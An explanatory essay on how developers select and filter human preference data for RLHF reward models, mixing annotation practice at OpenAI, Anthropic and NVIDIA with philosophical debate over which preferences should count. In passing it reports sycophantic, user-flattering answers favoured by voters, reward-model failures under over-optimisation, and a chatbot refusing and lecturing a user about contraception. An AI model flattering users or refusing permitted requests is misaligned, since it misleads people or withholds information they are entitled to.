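# Selecting which human preference data reward models should learn from

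## How reward models learn from human judgements, and where data are selected

Developers train a reward model on human judgements so that it can score any AI output. They then train a second model, usually a chatbot, to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers adopted it because a language model after its initial training has only learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is different from answering a question helpfully. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but people can often tell which of two answers is better, even when they couldn't have written either.

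Annotators are people whose judgements of AI outputs developers collect as training data. Some are hired contractors, and others are ordinary users who click on the better of two replies. Their choices shape the finished system, so developers have to decide whose choices to collect and which to keep. This is partly quality control, such as discarding the work of someone who clicks at random, but it also involves a dispute about values. An annotator may choose an answer because it would be good for her, because she thinks it is right, or because it favours a group she belongs to, and it is far from obvious that a widely used AI system should learn from all these choices in the same way.

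### From choices to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at OpenAI used RLHF to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, annotators wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate about 13,000 of these examples. Next, for about 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked between four and nine machine-written answers. The researchers split each ranking into preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one the annotator preferred. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The researchers trained the reward model on these pairs. In the last step, the language model answered prompts that no annotator had labelled, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm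 adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

The passage from pairs to scores rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability.

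Training consists of moving the scores until the recorded choices look probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Take a reward model that currently puts A one point above B. If the annotator did choose A, the loss is 0.31 and the scores move only a little further apart. If she chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the scores move towards each other, with a push almost three times as strong. Now let a hundred annotators judge this pair, 73 of them for A and 27 for B. The many weak pushes and the few strong ones balance at a gap of almost exactly 1, which is how the score comes to encode a proportion of choices.

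The formula describes people's choices fairly well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared their reward models' predictions with the choices of annotators at the AI company Anthropic. Models trained only on judgements of helpfulness matched the curve closely, and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. The match holds for answers like those the annotators saw, but Bai and colleagues found serious failures once training pushed scores far above the range for such answers. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score, proportional to how far the language model's answers have drifted from those it gave before this training.

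*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can do without a separate reward model by rewriting the Bradley–Terry loss in terms of the language model's own probabilities. The method trains on the same preference pairs, so the choice of pairs matters just as much.

Neither version accounts for who chose, or why. A gap of 1 fits a crowd in which everyone picks A 73% of the time, but it fits equally well a crowd in which 73% always pick A and the rest never do. The effect of pooling such people is a separate mathematical question. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists what the single number combines: honesty, tone, length and taste, but also the annotator's psychology and culture and the on-screen interface.

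Developers can also collect the reasons for people's choices. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, annotators wrote a short justification of each choice, and a language model sorted the justifications by topic. Annotators cited helpfulness, correctness or similar qualities in 90.1% of the justifications, style in 5.9%, and factors such as the answer's similarity to the prompt in 1.4%. They gave these reasons after NVIDIA had told them to attend to substance, and their actual reasons may have been different. The Bradley–Terry loss does not use the justifications.

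### Where data are selected

Developers who want a reward model to learn some preferences and not others must control this mostly through the data. InstructGPT and Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, both from 2022, are old now, but the two teams described their procedures in unusual detail. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data along with their collection methods.

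Selecting preference data starts with choosing who gives the judgements. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers. A screening test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how often they ranked answers the same way, with a soft cutoff of 75% for both. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts and stated for which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

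Anthropic recruited workers in the United States who held a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. It later hired on Upwork as well. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers read samples of these workers' conversations and kept the good writers, because they conjectured that people who write well also judge well. They did not screen workers for agreement.

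The instructions given to annotators also affect which preferences end up in the data. While collecting training data, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so a contractor whose views hadn't changed could properly choose different answers in the two phases. Anthropic largely let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though it told them that lying isn't helpful. In the harmlessness half of the project, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful of two replies, so the reply they chose is labelled as the worse one. Reward models trained mainly on one half did much worse than chance on the other.

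Data are also selected through the choice of prompts and answers. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its employees. More than 96% of the data was in English. Anthropic's workers wrote their own prompts. A label records only that one answer was judged better than the other on the screen, and both may be wrong. Lambert reports that the data work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related model.

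*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) shows how much the source of the data can matter. It studies sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when correction or disagreement is called for. When users had made an invalid claim about morals or personal relations, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, favoured the more validating answer by a margin of 23.4%. Preferences in another dataset, Community Alignment, favoured the less validating answer by 2.3%.

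After collecting judgements, developers discard some of them, a step known as filtering. OpenAI dropped ties. Anthropic let workers grade how strongly they preferred an answer, then discarded the judgements with the weakest grade and weighted the rest equally.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a more recent NVIDIA dataset, filters more strictly. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions scored pairs of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with three to five people scoring each pair. The researchers kept the three scores closest to one another. If these lay more than two points apart, they removed the pair, because such a gap suggested that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something. If five people give −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3, for example, the last three scores are kept and their average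 rounds to 2. The dataset then records that the second answer is better and omits the two scores that favoured the first.

This example already includes aggregation, the rule that turns several people's judgements into one training signal. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor label most comparisons, so it mostly had nothing to aggregate at this stage. Disagreements between contractors were then combined only in the training loss, where nobody could see them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) objects that reward models learn to predict the majority's label, and that the final score no longer shows whether anyone disagreed. OpenAI raised a related concern in its public announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which said that the average annotator's preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text disproportionately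 affects a minority whose preferences should weigh more.

### What annotator agreement measures

Developers commonly judge the quality of such data by annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same judgement on the same item. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3%, so the screening is unlikely to explain the agreement. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues called poor. This figure is not strictly comparable with InstructGPT's because it measures agreement between workers and researchers, not among workers.

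The remaining disagreement has several causes. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that taking the majority vote of three annotators raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, which is consistent with some individual labels being mistakes. Difficulty also mattered, as the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Their agreement rose to about 95% after they discussed a comparison. They were comparing summaries, where a missed detail can decide which one is better, and there is no reason to expect discussion to help as much with a question about abortion or taxes. Bai and colleagues also noticed that workers who more often raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores, so filtering on agreement would have penalised the people with the most demanding conversations.

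High agreement between annotators can also result from filtering. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. HelpSteer3-Preference reaches 0.89, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the removal of outliers and disputed items. In its predecessor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), initial agreement was low. It rose to 0.706 for helpfulness ratings after NVIDIA kept the three closest ratings and its vendor removed annotators who often disagreed with others. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) used the individual annotators' ratings in HelpSteer2 to infer which answer each preferred, and found a kappa of 0.389 for those preferences and 0.268 for a second dataset. Because the 0.706 is for ratings of single answers rather than preferences between two, comparing these figures does not measure the filter's effect exactly. Still,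 a kappa of 0.89 after filtering is weak evidence of how much annotators agreed before it.

Agreement among annotators also doesn't show that other people share their preferences. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on the judgements of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. This is good evidence that the models had not merely memorised individual tastes, but all five groups had passed the same test and worked from the same instructions. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in its announcement and gave no guarantee that the models follow the preferences of any broader group.

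Since then, developers have supplemented or replaced human choices with AI judgements based on written rubrics and, for tasks such as mathematics where an answer is right or wrong, with automatic checks. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) applied the rubric approach to harmlessness. Wang and colleagues argue that human feedback remains important where no automatic check exists, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

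### Three kinds of preference

Suppose an annotator sees the prompt "Should our town raise its property tax?" She owns a house, and the increase would cost her 600 dollars a year. One answer argues against the increase. A second argues for it, with the money going to the poorest households. A third argues for it, with the money going to the schools of her religious community. She has no children, so she would get nothing back.

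A self-regarding preference concerns only one's own life or welfare, and hers is for the first answer, which saves her 600 dollars. A moral preference is based on what a person thinks is right or good for everyone, and hers is for the second answer if she believes that the poorest have the best claim to the money. The third answer appeals to a group-identifying preference, which a person holds because it expresses membership of a group or favours that group. This answer costs her as much as the second, and she may even think it less fair.

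Suppose three of her neighbours compare only the first two answers and all choose the one against the tax. The reward model receives three identical labels, but the neighbours have different reasons. One wants to keep the money, another thinks it wrong to tax people's homes, and the third belongs to a party that campaigns against every new tax and would feel disloyal choosing anything else.

A preference can be common in a group without being group-identifying. Most farmers in a district may like answers with detailed weather data, but because the data are useful on a farm, not as a way of being farmers. People can also have mixed motives. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* reports that some economists think people have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's, while others think that what we call a preference partly reflects social norms, ethical duties and legal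 constraints. Our homeowner might choose the second answer both because she thinks it is just and because people like her are supposed to think so.

Many judgements belong to none of the three kinds, such as which of two proofs is correct or which explanation is easier to follow. An annotator also may not be expressing her own preference. InstructGPT's contractors had instructions to infer what the user who wrote the prompt wanted, so on the property tax question they would have been choosing on that user's behalf. This is one of several roles that annotators can play.

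## Philosophical arguments over which preferences should count

Philosophers and economists were arguing about which preferences should count long before reward models existed. The argument grew out of utilitarianism, the view that the best policy is the one that brings the greatest total benefit to the people it affects. Many economists measure benefit by how far people get what they prefer, so a utilitarian who uses this measure adds up everyone's preferences. Developers do something similar when they pool annotators' choices into one score, and they face the same problem that some people prefer others to suffer.

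Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, uses an example from the economist Amartya Sen to explain the difficulty of judging outcomes by satisfaction alone. A society has two members, one richer than the other. In one possible future, the government gives some of the richer person's money to the poorer person. In another, the poorer person enjoys torturing the richer one, and the government allows it. Sen stipulates that each person is equally satisfied in both futures. Anyone who looks only at amounts of satisfaction must then call the two futures equally good. Telling them apart requires knowing where the satisfaction comes from, which preference pairs don't record.

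### Malice and numbers

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known mathematical defence of measuring social welfare by adding up individuals' utilities, but in a 1977 essay he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. He reasoned that utilitarians take account of other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. He still considered a malicious person part of the moral community, whose other preferences should count.

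The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that utilitarians could do without such exclusions. He conceded that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews would have to prevail if it were intense enough to outweigh their suffering, but said that no actual Nazi had desires that intense. Chang replies that even weak desires can outweigh the suffering if enough people have them. Suppose a persecution takes 1,000 units of satisfaction from its one victim and gives each persecutor one unit. Then 1,001 persecutors are enough to justify it. Counting malicious satisfaction at a hundredth of its normal weight only raises the threshold to 100,001. Chang therefore wants malicious preferences excluded entirely.

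The same reasoning applies to preference data. If a developer gives hostile judgements a low weight, the result still depends on how many hostile annotators there are. But nobody can reliably identify malice from a label, and under total exclusion, a well-meaning annotator's judgements that are mistaken for hostile ones are ignored rather than given less weight.

### Dworkin and double counting

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a wider exclusion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He divided preferences into personal ones, about what one gets oneself, and external ones, about what other people should get. In his example, a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students may support the policy because it improves his chances, or because he despises black people. Dworkin would count the first preference and ignore the second. He would also ignore kindly external preferences,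 and moral ones such as the wish to ban contraception. Applied to the homeowner who was asked about property tax, this rule would count only her preference for the answer that saves her 600 dollars.

Dworkin's reason was that including external preferences means counting some people twice. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers about how a city should divide its budget. Answer A favours the eastern district, where 40 of them live, and answer B favours the west, where the other 60 live. If everyone chooses by their own interests, B wins 60 to 40. But if 25 westerners choose A because they think the easterners more deserving, A wins 65 to 35. In Dworkin's view, the losing westerners have not been treated equally, because the result depended on how highly other people thought of the easterners.

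Yet "double counting" is wrong as a description of a ballot, because nobody has voted twice. The 100 annotators cast 100 votes, and the 25 gave up the chance to vote for their own district.

The objection to multiple counting fits better when someone adds up strengths of preference. Suppose each answer is worth one point to every resident of the district it favours, which gives A 40 points from the easterners and B 60 from the other district. Suppose also that 25 of those 60 residents care about each easterner's gain a twentieth as much as about their own. For each of the 25, concern for the 40 easterners comes to two points, which outweighs the one point she loses, so she chooses A. The totals become 90 for A and 60 for B. Each easterner's point now counts for 2.25, because it enters the sum once through himself and 25 more times, at a twentieth of its value, through people who wish him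 well. The economist Ng, writing in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 1999, rejects this kind of multiple counting and wants social evaluation to ignore concern for others, whether kind or malicious.

But if the 25 feel no particular sympathy and are acting on a belief about what people deserve, their two points measure how strongly they hold that belief. Adding these points gives weight to an opinion rather than counting the easterners' welfare again.

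The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to Dworkin that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them, and the legal scholar Edwin Baker called leaving them out "half counting". Chang judges that Dworkin's double-counting charge begs the question, since counting these preferences looks like counting twice only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later said the phrase "double counting" was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it".

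He then argued from equality. A Nazi wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews fewer. Utilitarians weigh everyone's preferences equally, so they cannot be neutral about a demand to weigh them unequally. Chang finds this argument too sweeping, because it would also exclude preferences based on any political theory that competes with utilitarianism, including egalitarian theories such as John Rawls's. It is also not strictly contradictory to think a theory false and still count the wishes of those who believe it. But Chang accepts that a utilitarian who counts political convictions may sacrifice some people's interests to a doctrine she thinks mistaken, because it is popular. This seems the stronger objection to counting external preferences, and it doesn't depend on anyone being counted twice.

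Even a developer who accepted Dworkin's rule would find it hard to apply to preference data, because filtering can only remove judgements. If the developer removes the 25, A still wins by 40 to 35, though its lead in Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 0.62 to 0.13. A count of personal preferences would put B ahead by 0.41, but to make that count the developer would have to know what the 25 would have chosen if they had thought only of themselves, which means asking them a different question. The rule also allows some personal preferences that many people would want to exclude, such as a law school applicant's preference for segregation because it reduces the competition.

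### Laundering preferences

Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, compares output filters with input filters. Legal rights are output filters because they forbid certain decisions however many people want them. Input filters exclude certain preferences before they are counted. A fixed rule that stops a chatbot from producing slurs is an output filter in this sense, and discarding annotators' judgements before training is an input filter.

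Goodin favours input filters partly because output filters are clumsy. After an output filter removes some options, hostile preferences can still influence the choice among the rest. Removing every option that might attract hostility also discards decent preferences about those options. For example, a developer who drops all prompts about immigration keeps out hostility to immigrants, but also loses immigrants' own opinions of the answers.

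His other reason concerns dignity. A state that weighs a degrading preference has already disrespected its target, even if a constitutional right later stops that preference from winning. Goodin thinks people confer dignity mostly through symbols and gestures, and proposes, for instance, that parliaments extend their ban on insulting fellow members to cover insults to citizens. This reason is weaker for training data because a label in a private dataset is hardly a public gesture, though a developer's published rules about which judgements it accepts might be one.

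Goodin argues that utilitarians can often discard some preferences and still respect people's preferences, because the grounds for doing so lie within them. People choose without knowing the facts. They have wants they wish they didn't have, as a smoker may wish to be free of the craving. They may also agree not to meddle in others' lives if the others do the same. Someone who would enjoy seeing a chatbot mock her neighbours' religion may accept a filter on such preferences because it also protects her own religion. Goodin concedes that this bargain gives nothing to a minority so weak that the majority will never need its restraint, and that only the majority's moral principles protect such people.

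### What people would want if they knew more

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi develops the point about ignorance with the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than medicine A. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for A. Harsanyi wants welfare economics and ethics to use informed preferences. He also discounts "spurious" preferences, which include compulsions, as well as tastes that people profess because they are fashionable and sometimes come to believe they have.

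An annotator who prefers a confident but false medical answer would probably reject it if she knew the facts, and few people would object to a developer correcting for that. Ng also thinks it uncontroversial that informed preferences should prevail where ignorance is the main problem, and cites the wide support for adding fluoride to drinking water.

But someone has to decide what a better-informed person would want. Harsanyi says in an endnote that an observer can define Ron's informed preferences only by using the observer's own best information, which may be wrong. Observers with different information will define them differently, and Ron, using his own beliefs, will conclude that he already has his informed preferences. This may be tolerable on a question about vaccines, where there is evidence to appeal to, but a developer who asks what annotators "would really want" on abortion or taxes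 has much more room to substitute its own opinion.

Better information also doesn't eliminate malicious preferences, since a sadist can be well informed. Harsanyi therefore needed a separate exclusion. By 1992 it was as broad as Dworkin's, since he excluded all external preferences from social utility in another endnote. In his earlier work, as Chang notes, he had treated concern for family and friends as part of a person's own preferences and counted it in social utility.

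### What the sum adds up

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "preference". Welfare preferences are about what is good for oneself. All-things-considered preferences are about what is best overall, including social and moral considerations. Elicited preferences are whatever a particular method collects, such as clicks on the better of two replies.

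The distinction affects what one may do with the data, because the main argument for adding preferences up is a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every person, and also the AI system, chooses consistently under risk, that everyone agrees about the probabilities, and that the system prefers x to y whenever every person does. Then the system's ranking of outcomes must follow a weighted sum of the individual ones:

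U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁(x) is how highly the first person ranks outcome x, and w₁ is her fixed weight. The theorem doesn't set the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a person who has an equal chance of being anyone in society and therefore cares equally about how each life goes.

That argument makes sense for welfare preferences. But if people's rankings already include concern for others, the sum no longer measures total welfare, and popular people's interests are counted many times, as the easterners' were. If the rankings express moral convictions, equal weights are hard to justify. Not knowing which person you will be gives you a reason to care how each person's life goes, but no reason to think everyone's moral opinions are equally likely to be right.

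Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of users who say they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories. If the aim is the users' immediate welfare, counting their answers equally is reasonable. If the aim is to find out what the chatbot should do, the writers whose stories it copies should have a say too, and one might even give them a veto.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that most annotators in RLHF express neither welfare nor all-things-considered preferences. When a developer asks which reply is less harmful, an annotator judges how well each reply meets a standard. Her label is evidence about harmfulness, so the developer has to decide who judges harmfulness well. If most annotators don't notice antisemitic tropes, counting all labels equally will teach the reward model to miss them too. They suggest choosing annotators whom the harm would affect most directly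 or, where people disagree sharply, giving all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. The second rule would give a veto to anyone with extreme views, so it needs some limit on which objections qualify.

### Moral preferences as training data

Dworkin's rule against counting preferences about how other people should fare would require a developer to discard most judgements of harmlessness. When a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, for example, annotators who choose the refusal gain nothing by it. They choose it because they think helping would be wrong.

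Dworkin could ignore such preferences because he was considering a whole political community, where the neighbour has his own vote. An annotation project lacks that safeguard. InstructGPT's small pool of contractors left out nearly everyone the model would affect. People outside the pool, future generations and animals can influence a reward model only if some annotator cares about them. A dataset containing only self-regarding preferences would give them no weight. This is a strong reason to keep moral preferences, and more so the smaller the pool.

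The case against counting moral preferences also starts from the fact that they concern other people's lives. Suppose an adult asks about contraception, and annotators who think contraception is sinful choose a reply that refuses and lectures her. These annotators are also acting on a moral preference and gain nothing themselves, but the user is denied information she has a right to know. Moral preferences can also be dogma, held because everyone nearby holds them, and a reward model trained on them will give high scores to replies that follow the dogma, even when the user doesn't share it.

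A filter that sorts preferences by kind can't separate the dog case from the contraception case, since both refusals rest on moral preferences. An obvious difference is that only the first request threatens someone else, but people with strong moral views often dispute what counts as harm. Baker proposed a narrower filter, which would remove only preferences that deny people's equal worth. Chang reports that other legal theorists found this would leave many preferences in. For example, a man may believe that certain jobs are immoral for women without believing that women matter less.

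A more radical doubt concerns where moral preferences come from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine arguments that natural selection shaped our values for reproductive success, regardless of whether they were true. They compare this to learning that somebody slipped you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be correct, but you would no longer have grounds for it. Some versions of the argument apply to all moral values, and others only to particular ones, such as the desire for retribution or the ranking of humans above other animals.

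If the arguments against particular values succeed, annotators' moral intuitions on those subjects are poor evidence of what is right, however many annotators share them. But these arguments don't justify falling back on self-interest, because some philosophers use the same reasoning to undermine egoism and defend impartial benevolence. Arguments against all values can't guide data selection, since they would also undermine any standard a developer used to pick the better judgements. Dale and Saad call all these arguments extremely controversial. They hold that even an unsound one can reasonably lower someone's confidence in a moral view, and they favour a "parliamentary" approach, which gives weight to several moral views instead of relying on one.

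### Group-identifying preferences

Loyalty is part of most people's lives, and few would want an AI system that treated it as a defect. A parent does nothing wrong by preferring advice that puts her own children first. Members of a minority may also favour their group in self-defence. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators see nothing wrong with a reply that contains a slur, and the ten who belong to the insulted group all reject it. A filter that removes judgements favouring the annotator's own group would remove only those ten rejections. People in the majority would lose less, because their preferences about how others describe them rarely look like group preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the people most affected by a harm also tend to know the most about it, so the filter would discard some of the best evidence.

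But group loyalty has a long record of turning into hostility. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that it finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable, and objected that a utilitarian calculation might well favour removing the minority.

Group preferences can do damage even without hostility. Chang describes a white man who wishes black people well and enjoys their success, but enjoys the success of other whites more. Suppose a pool has 90 people from one group and ten from another, nobody dislikes anyone, and each person cares about each fellow group member's gain a twentieth as much as about his own. If an evaluator adds up all these preferences, a one-point gain counts for 5.45 points when it goes to a member of the larger group and 1.45 when it goes to a member of the smaller one. Each member of the larger group therefore gets nearly four times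 the weight, even though both groups feel the same loyalty.

There is some justification for treating a minority's group preferences more leniently than a majority's. But the same people may be a minority in one country and a majority in another, and a minority can be hostile to a smaller one. It seems better to ask whether the annotator would accept the same treatment for other groups. Annotators who reject a slur against their own group usually would, so their preference is at least partly moral. The homeowner who wants the new tax to go to her own community's schools might not accept the same arrangement for other communities. Preference labels don't record whether an annotator would pass this test, so a developer who wanted to apply it would have to collect annotators' reasons or show them the same case with the groups swapped.

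### Which humans, and who decides

People who speak of aligning AI with "human preferences" often don't say which humans they mean. A tutoring system in a school serves pupils, parents, teachers and the taxpayers who fund it, and their preferences partly conflict. Someone has to decide how much each group counts before the system has a single set of preferences to learn. Dale and Saad argue that whose preferences should count depends on how far the system's effects reach. If a personal assistant can affect only its owner, it may be fine for it to follow the owner's preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's whims.

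Because people continue to disagree about values, some philosophers look for a fair way to choose principles for AI instead of asking which values are correct. They draw on Rawls, who sought principles of justice that people with different religions and philosophies could each accept. One approach is to look for principles that already have wide support for different reasons, and human rights are the usual candidate. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position or beliefs. Researchers have since tried this thought experiment with real participants. A third approach is to rely on voting and public debate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people a system affects should negotiate standards for it, with different standards for different systems. They expect people to agree on such standards more easily than on a single ranking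 of all outcomes.

Selecting preferences through a fair procedure has a clear advantage over the exclusions that Harsanyi and Dworkin proposed, because a person can accept a fair decision that went against her. But somebody still has to invite the participants and decide what fairness requires, and people who agree on words such as "harm" may disagree about which cases they cover. Whoever imagines a hypothetical agreement also sets its terms, which is a further risk. Fair procedures also leave open what participants should express. Asking people to vote for their own interests is a different procedure from asking them to vote for what they think is right, even if the voters are the same.

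### The charge of paternalism

Any of these exclusions can be criticised as paternalistic, because the developer puts its own judgement in place of other adults'. Harsanyi thought it morally unacceptable to ask competent adults to live by other people's values, and he would allow coercion to stop self-damaging behaviour only when the damage to the person was utterly intolerable or innocent bystanders would suffer serious harm. But he distinguished coercion from declining to help. He wrote that nobody may forcibly keep an alcoholic from drinking, but that people don't have to buy him another drink. Declining to train on a preference is closer to declining to help, since the annotator may still hold the preference and act on it. The comparison weakens if most people come to rely on a few AI systems, because they then can't get that help elsewhere.

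A more direct reply is that developers never have an unfiltered dataset to interfere with. OpenAI screened its contractors, for example, and NVIDIA dropped outlying scores. Even a developer that keeps every label needs a rule for combining them, and in a close comparison that rule determines whose preference prevails. All of these choices exclude some people's judgements, usually without anyone defending the exclusion on moral grounds.

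This reply refutes the idea that leaving the data alone would be neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular filter. Missing someone's opinion because the budget ran out is different from discarding it because of its content. By Goodin's own reasoning about dignity, discarding an opinion for its content can be an insult to the person who holds it. He would let officials override mistaken preferences where the public will later approve, and he relied on elections to check whether it did. Annotators and users have no vote on a developer's filtering rules, and they can hardly object to an exclusion the developer has never disclosed.

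## What annotators are for, and schemes for sorting their preferences

A developer that discards an annotator's judgement may be correcting a mistake, losing information or ignoring a vote, depending on what it hired the annotator to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators (extension, evidence and authority) and finds that developers seldom say which they have in mind.

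### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension role, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge thousands of answers. An annotator should choose what the designers would choose, and if she doesn't, they have no reason to keep her choice.

In the evidence role, annotators tell designers something the designers don't already know. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's beliefs or values, such as whether people in a region find a word offensive. Designers who disagree with the annotators have a reason to change their minds, though other evidence may outweigh it.

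In the authority role, annotators' choices bind the designers, at least to some degree, because the annotators represent the public. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. He thinks an annotator can share in this authority as part of a group drawn at random from the population, but a lone annotator doesn't have any just because a company hired her. The company probably also has to agree to be bound. The arrangement is fragile because the company still writes the questions and counts the votes. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then leave them alone. But laws usually protect such agencies, while a panel of annotators may have only the company's promise.

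Applied to judgements of harm, Coyne's advice for each role looks roughly like this:

| Role | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to check judgements | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Does this answer break our harm policy? | Designers' own labels, annotator agreement | Usually one majority label |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, could this answer hurt someone? | Annotator agreement | Usually one majority label |
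| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people here call this answer harmful? | Neither agreement nor designers' labels | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be allowed to give this answer? | Neither agreement nor designers' labels | A fair voting rule, with majority rule as the starting point |

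Developers can still check for carelessness in the last two rows, for instance by putting the same question to the same person twice.

### One dissenting judgement in three roles

A user asks a chatbot to plan a five-day fast, and it replies with a schedule and a few warnings. Ten annotators judge whether the answer is harmful. Nine say no, but the tenth, who once had an eating disorder, says yes.

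If the annotators are extending the designers' judgement, and company policy allows diet advice with warnings, the tenth annotator has made an error even if she is right about fasting. The designers can correct her label, and they can reasonably replace her if she keeps departing from the policy.

If the annotators are supplying evidence about whether the answer could hurt someone, the weight of her dissent should depend on how much she knows. Suppose that harm and no harm were equally likely beforehand and that the annotators make their mistakes independently. If all ten are right 70% of the time, the nine-to-one vote makes the odds about 880 to 1 that the answer is harmless. But if she is right 99% of the time about this subject and the others only 55%, the same vote makes the odds about 16 to 1 that the answer is harmful, and a developer who had removed her as an outlier would have discarded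 the best evidence it had. If the question is instead what the community thinks, nobody in the group is mistaken. Her answer helps to show that about a tenth of people may consider such advice harmful, and a majority label would erase that.

If the annotators have authority, she has cast a vote. Under majority rule she loses nine to one and has to accept the result. The designers may not discard her vote because they think she is wrong, or overrule the other nine because she has convinced them. Coyne adds that the annotators' verdict must still be a reasonable view of what "harmful" means.

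Some of these roles are incompatible. A company can't select annotators for agreeing with its designers and then claim that they speak independently for the public. It can combine evidence with authority, as a jury does. People accept a jury's verdict partly for its accuracy and partly for how the court chose the jurors. A company can also combine extension with evidence if its designers want annotators to follow the facts, or the community's views, rather than the designers' own opinions.

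Coyne finds that real projects mix roles less carefully. He classes InstructGPT as extension, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But they also asked candidate annotators which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which makes sense only if annotators know things the researchers don't. He classes Anthropic's early work as evidence, but notes that its researchers discussed hard cases with workers in a chat channel, which diluted the workers' independent judgement. He worries more about companies that advertise one role and use another. If a company says the public decided what its chatbot may say, but kept control of those decisions, it appears to have passed on responsibility that it still has.

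### When agreement is a sign of quality

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) showed how much agreement between annotators depends on what they think their task is. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second applied detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech.

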